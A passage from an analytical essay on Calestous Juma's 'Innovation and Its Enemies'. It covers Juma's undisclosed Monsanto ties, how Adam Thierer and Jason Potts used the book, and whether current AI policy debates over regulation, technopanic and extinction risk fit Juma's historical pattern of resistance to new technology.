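Juma replied that Monsanto had not paid him, that he had drawn on his 2011 book *The New Harvest*, and that he had not changed his views. He compared the request to an invitation to speak at a conference. He told the Globe that the lack of disclosure "may have been bad judgment on my part". He said in his *Statement on Agricultural Biotechnology* (Juma, 2015) that he had long believed that for Africa the risks of not adopting transgenic crops exceeded any potential risks from adopting them. He added that he had served as a trustee of institutions that promote organic farming.

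The record supports Juma's account of his views. He had made much the same case in *Nature* in 2011, as summarized in ISAAA's *Juma: Africa Must be Open to New Biotechnology Tools*, and his working paper on biotechnology's role in farming, *Technological Abundance for Global Agriculture* (2012), came out more than a year before the email. A Kennedy School spokesman said in The Harvard Crimson's *Prof Failed To Disclose Connection to Company in Paper* that Monsanto had not paid him. The Crimson pointed out that Harvard's conflict-of-interest policy covered only financial conflicts. Some critics blamed Monsanto more than Juma. Community Alliance for Global Justice's *Juma and Monsanto* objected to the company secretly courting academics whose standing the public had helped pay for, whatever effect the emails had on Juma.

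None of these reports concerns *Innovation and Its Enemies* or gives evidence that Monsanto had any part in it. The launch release describes the book as the product of 16 years' work, which would mean that Juma started it long before Sachs wrote to him. But the episode does show that Juma helped with a Monsanto publicity plan and did not tell his readers, although the company had a large stake in one of the book's nine cases. That is a good reason to check his chapter on transgenic crops against other sources, but it does not refute the chapter.

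The Desertcart reviewer accepted Juma's explanation but found an awkward sentence near the end of the book. Juma writes there that the "perceived independence" of studies of new technologies is "critical to their effectiveness as sources of credible information". By that standard, he should have told readers of the 2014 paper where the idea for it came from.

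## How free-market writers and AI policy debates have used the book

Adam Thierer, who endorsed the book, is a leading advocate of *permissionless innovation*, the view that people should be free by default to experiment with new technologies and that governments should deal with harms as they appear. He contrasts this with the *precautionary principle*, under which governments may restrict a technology with plausible serious risks before anyone has proved harm. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), an essay for the Technology Liberation Front, he describes the choice as whether to treat innovation as innocent until proven guilty or guilty until proven innocent.

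### Thierer's review

Thierer reviewed Juma's book for the Technology Liberation Front in July 2016. He predicted that it would be among the decade's most important books on innovation policy and said it was already almost certain to be his book of the year. He thought no other scholar of technology policy had shown so well how psychological biases come to shape the attitudes of companies and governments.

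He nevertheless read the cases mainly as politics, describing them as accounts of "sectoral protectionism, special interest rent-seeking, and regulatory capture" (an industry's control of the rules meant to restrain it). His favourite was the margarine case, which he called one of the best studies of crony capitalism ever written. He was a little surprised that Juma had left out public choice economists, who explain political decisions by the self-interest of the people who make and lobby for them.

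Thierer also compared Juma with two writers the book doesn't mention. Virginia Postrel divides people into supporters of "dynamism" and of "stasis", and Robert Atkinson into "modernizers" and "preservationists". Thierer thought Juma was describing the same split. Two camps fit Juma's account less well than they fit Thierer's own contrast between permission and precaution. All the sources of resistance Juma describes can affect the same person, and a dairy farmer who wanted margarine banned might also have been quick to buy a tractor.

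One of Thierer's three complaints concerned Juma's call for better public communication about risk. Because Juma also believes that technology is advancing exponentially, Thierer asked whether society wouldn't face endless *technopanics*, his term for public alarms he considers exaggerated, however much anyone educated the public. The question is fair, but Juma didn't rely on communication as heavily as Thierer implies. Juma had told an interviewer that facts can harden resistance if they don't address people's losses.

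The second complaint was about Juma's vaguely described "decisive" leaders. Thierer couldn't see what would stop them from adopting the precautionary principle wholesale.

His third complaint was that inclusive innovation might give vested interests a veto over technologies they disliked. Bates raised a similar worry about public participation. The objection is stronger against some of Juma's proposals than others. Retraining workers or offering a threatened firm a share in a joint venture doesn't let anyone block a product. But Juma also suggested introducing a new technology first in products that don't compete with existing ones, which comes much closer to a veto. The dairy industry, for example, would have welcomed margarine being sold only to buyers such as soap makers.

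### What Thierer took from the book

Thierer returned to Juma in a 2018 essay for the Technology Liberation Front, answering critics who accuse technologists of "techno-chauvinism", a belief that technology is always the best solution. He quoted Juma's remark that opponents of innovation appeal to traditions "as if traditions themselves were not inventions". Much of the surrounding passage repeats his 2016 review almost word for word. In January 2022, while recommending J. Storrs Hall's *Where Is My Flying Car?*, he called Juma's book in passing the best history of resistance to technological change. Both times he drew on Juma's history but not his proposed remedies.

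His own book *Evasive Entrepreneurs and the Future of Governance* shows how far apart the two men were on remedies. Thierer (2020) defends innovators who don't always conform to social or legal norms, and who launch a product first and ask forgiveness later. In the introduction he writes that many innovations began as more or less illegal acts, which governments, powerful institutions or private interests opposed. This could summarize several of Juma's chapters, but Thierer names McCloskey at that point and doesn't name Juma anywhere in the text of the introduction.

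Thierer hopes that evading rules will bring about changes that legislatures won't make. He expects vested interests inside and outside government to defend the status quo "at all costs", so he wants innovators to create products that the public comes to rely on and officials then find hard to take away. He calls the more defiant forms of this "technological civil disobedience". Juma would have recognized this account of vested interests, and he had argued that getting useful products into people's hands works better than rebutting critics. But he never suggested breaking the rules to do this.

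### Potts's bargain with the losers

The economist Jason Potts makes fuller use of Juma in *Innovation Commons* (2019), whose ninth chapter, "Inclusive Innovation Policy", builds on both permissionless innovation and Juma's work. Potts distinguishes two kinds of innovation policy. A government can support the "friends of innovation", mostly by backing investment in innovation, or oppose the "enemies of innovation", who stifle new ideas to protect their existing investments and income. Potts thinks governments usually take the first approach but would do better with the second.

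Potts then takes up inclusive innovation, an idea Thierer had found very vague, and recasts it as a "new social contract". The government's main job would be to help winners and losers agree on compensation for the losers. Potts calls this Coasean bargaining, after Ronald Coase, one of the thinkers Carden had wanted to see in Juma's book.

Suppose, using invented figures, that margarine is worth $100 million a year to households and costs dairy farmers $60 million. Any annual payment from households to farmers between those two sums would leave both sides better off than a ban. But millions of households can't negotiate with thousands of farmers, so the government would have to arrange the deal, relying partly on what the farmers said about their losses. If they claimed $110 million and the government believed them, the deal would fall through even though margarine was worth more to households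 than the farmers would actually lose. Mokyr had given much the same reasons why compensation so rarely happens.

The two halves of Potts's policy also conflict. The dairy farmers were both enemies of innovation by his definition, since they used the law to protect their income, and the losers he wants to compensate. Compensating people for their losses gives them less reason to resist, but if the government pays the most to those who resist hardest, the next threatened industry will learn to resist. The policy therefore needs a way to measure losses that doesn't depend on how much trouble the losers cause.

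Potts is closer to Juma than Thierer is, because he accepts that the losers have a claim. But the opponents of innovation Potts describes are a narrower group than Juma's, because they are protecting investments and income. Juma also wrote about people defending a way of life or a cultural identity, such as calligraphers, and it is hard to say what payment would compensate them for losing it.

### Where Juma differs from both

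Like these readers, Juma wanted to keep the future open to experiment and thought that suppressing innovation strengthened people who wanted to preserve the status quo. Thierer quotes him on this and reasonably concludes that he leaned towards openness. But in the same passage Juma says that the experimenting should be "inclusive and transparent", a standard that an entrepreneur who evades the regulator doesn't meet.

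Juma and Thierer also disagreed about when regulation should begin. In a passage that Thierer quotes, Juma opposes "rigid laws whose adoption needs to be guided by evidence of harm" and prefers flexible standards that allow "continuous assessment of emerging safety issues". Thierer also likes flexibility and favours *soft law*, meaning informal tools such as industry standards and official guidance, though he accepts formal regulation for some serious risks. But continuous assessment means examining the product from the start. Permissionless innovation usually means releasing the product and addressing problems later, "if they develop at all", as Thierer, O'Sullivan and Russell put it in *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy* (2017).

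Juma also trusted public institutions more than Thierer does. He wanted "entrepreneurialism exercised in the public arena", meaning leaders who champion new technologies with the support of scientific advice. Thierer's political entrepreneurs are private innovators who put pressure on officials. The dairy industry's success with legislatures supports Thierer's position, but the standards that made refrigerators safer are hard to explain if regulation is mostly an obstacle.

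### The trail in AI policy

Near the end of the book, Juma discusses fields that will need political leadership. According to Thierer's review, Juma expected that leaders would have to balance "the benefits and risks of automation" as robots and artificial intelligence spread. He applied the phrase "the risk of catastrophic consequences" to synthetic biology and gene editing. His aim was to limit unrest and resentment, so in this passage he treats AI mainly as a problem of how societies share gains and losses.

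Thierer's work on AI shows few traces of the book. Thierer's list of that work had well over a hundred entries by April 2025, including articles, testimony and podcasts. In a 2017 paper, Thierer, O'Sullivan and Russell recommend permissionless innovation for AI, but they rely on the history of the commercial internet in the 1990s. Thierer doesn't cite Juma in the 2022 essay on governance defaults.

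In *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right*, a study for the R Street Institute, Thierer (2023) cites Juma in a footnote to one sentence, where he writes that opponents emerge whenever new technologies challenge the status quo. In the next sentence, he writes that these opponents use public policy to protect incumbent companies. Thierer had earlier drawn that lesson from Juma's margarine chapter, but here he cites a different book for it. The study's argument would be the same without the footnote to Juma.

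Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) also don't mention Juma in their primer, *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, though one would expect them to. They compare alarm about AI with the "massive panic" that greeted electricity, and write that restricting electricity out of fear would have done great harm, but that people quickly came to see its benefits instead. Electricity is one of Juma's nine cases, and it supports their argument less well than they suppose. New York acted on the fear by having the dangerous lines buried, and electricity spread anyway.

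A month later, Thierer testified before the Joint Economic Committee of the US Congress. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth and Improve Governance*, Thierer (2024) asked for a "learning period" in which Congress would block many state laws, as well as new AI regulators, licensing schemes and open-ended liability. Existing laws, such as those on civil rights and consumer protection, would still apply. He didn't mention Juma, whose views would have only partly supported the proposal. Juma also wanted political leaders to keep learning, but he expected them to revise the standards as they learned.

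A self-described builder of technology applies Juma's pattern to AI more ambitiously on the website You On AI. You On AI's *Calestous Juma* asks whether a developer in Lagos will get the same chance as an engineer in San Francisco. The question is very much like Juma's own, but he died in 2017 and the answers aren't his. The site's Field Guide claims that his framework fits AI with "diagnostic precision" and that he looked at the structural sources of opposition rather than individual psychology. The second claim is wrong, or at least badly overstated, because Juma listed intuition and psychological factors among the sources of resistance and answered Bates by appealing to the amygdala.

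### Does AI fit Juma's pattern?

The economic side of the dispute over AI fits Juma's theory well. Thierer told Congress that AI would "completely upend" work in countless professions, and he cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that generative AI could raise world output by 7% over ten years. Juma would have asked who would receive that gain. His theory predicts strong resistance if people expect it to go to a few companies while everyone else risks losing work.

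People sometimes state these concerns openly, though. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues quote Michael Cuenco, an editor at the journal American Affairs, who wants to ban advanced AI permanently in many industries to preserve "economic security". When the White House asked for comments on AI in 2016, Thierer and colleagues were surprised to find that jobs were only a secondary concern for many of the harshest critics, who worried more about discrimination and social inequality. That supports Juma's emphasis on fairness, although complaining about biased algorithms is different from complaining that profits are shared unequally.

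An open letter of March 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems and warned that nonhuman minds might one day replace humanity. Two researchers, Struckman and Kupiec, then interviewed some of the early signatories. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues report that most of those interviewed did not expect the apocalypse the letter described, and many cared far more about present-day problems. Their stated fear did differ from their real one, as Juma would have predicted, but their real concern was with other harms of AI, and there is no sign that they were protecting their own incomes.

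Warnings from AI developers fit Juma's pattern least. In his histories, the alarm usually comes from people whose living depends on the old technology. But in May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues report that two months later OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling "superintelligence" and pledged 20% of its computing power to the problem.

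The closest parallel among the nine cases is Edison, who warned the public about one form of electricity while selling another. An AI company may likewise believe that AI is dangerous in anyone else's hands. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues quote Altman's complaint that his rival Elon Musk wants the world to be saved only if he is the one who saves it. Edison's warnings were self-interested but partly correct, so the parallel isn't a reason to ignore AI developers' warnings.

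Developers may also gain from the alarm. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues argue that the alarm is good marketing, since a product that could end the world must be very powerful. Regulation could also help the largest companies. Thierer told Congress that premature rules might devastate small AI firms and open-source projects, which publish their models for others to use and modify. If he is right, a strict licensing system would leave the biggest developers with fewer competitors, much as the margarine laws protected butter from competition.

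This reply works better for some proposals than for others. A large company could operate comfortably under licensing, but it would do much worse under the investor Ian Hogarth's plan to confine work on "God-like" AI to a single secure facility and outlaw it everywhere else. A company that backed licensing and fought everything stricter would look as if it were seeking protection from competition. OpenAI's pledge of computing power is harder to explain this way, because spending on safety research doesn't keep out rivals. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues treat the pledge as marketing, because it advertises how powerful the company expects its AI to become.

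It is also unclear how much of the public's fear comes from these campaigns. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues blame open letters and sensational reporting, and some of their figures support them. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. But Weiss-Blatt and colleagues also cite two Monmouth University polls, in which the share worried that AI could threaten humanity's existence rose from 44% in 2015 to 56% in 2023. Monmouth published the second poll on 15 February 2023, five weeks before the first open letter and a day before the New York Times column about a disturbing chatbot that the primer treats as a turning point. The letters can't have caused that rise, though earlier coverage may have had some effect. The rise is closer to Juma's view that interested parties exploit worries the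 public already has.

Even where AI fits the pattern, its critics may still be right. Juma's historical cases all ended well, so they can't show how often an alarm is justified. They also all involve technologies whose harms people could survive and correct. Permissionless innovation depends on this, because its advocates expect society to learn from mistakes. In his 2022 essay, Thierer himself allows strict precaution for harms that are, for example, irreversible or catastrophic. He thinks autonomous weapons already qualify, but he doesn't think most AI does.

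People who fear that AI could cause extinction mostly agree with him about ordinary AI applications but disagree about the most advanced systems. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whom the primer quotes, says that with an existential risk "we may have one chance, and that's it". Weiss-Blatt and colleagues reply that humanity has so far managed nuclear weapons without a world government, and should find it easier to manage a technology that isn't a weapon. The two sides dispute whether AI is the easier case. To settle this, they would need evidence about what the systems can do and whether anyone can control them, which the history of margarine doesn't provide.
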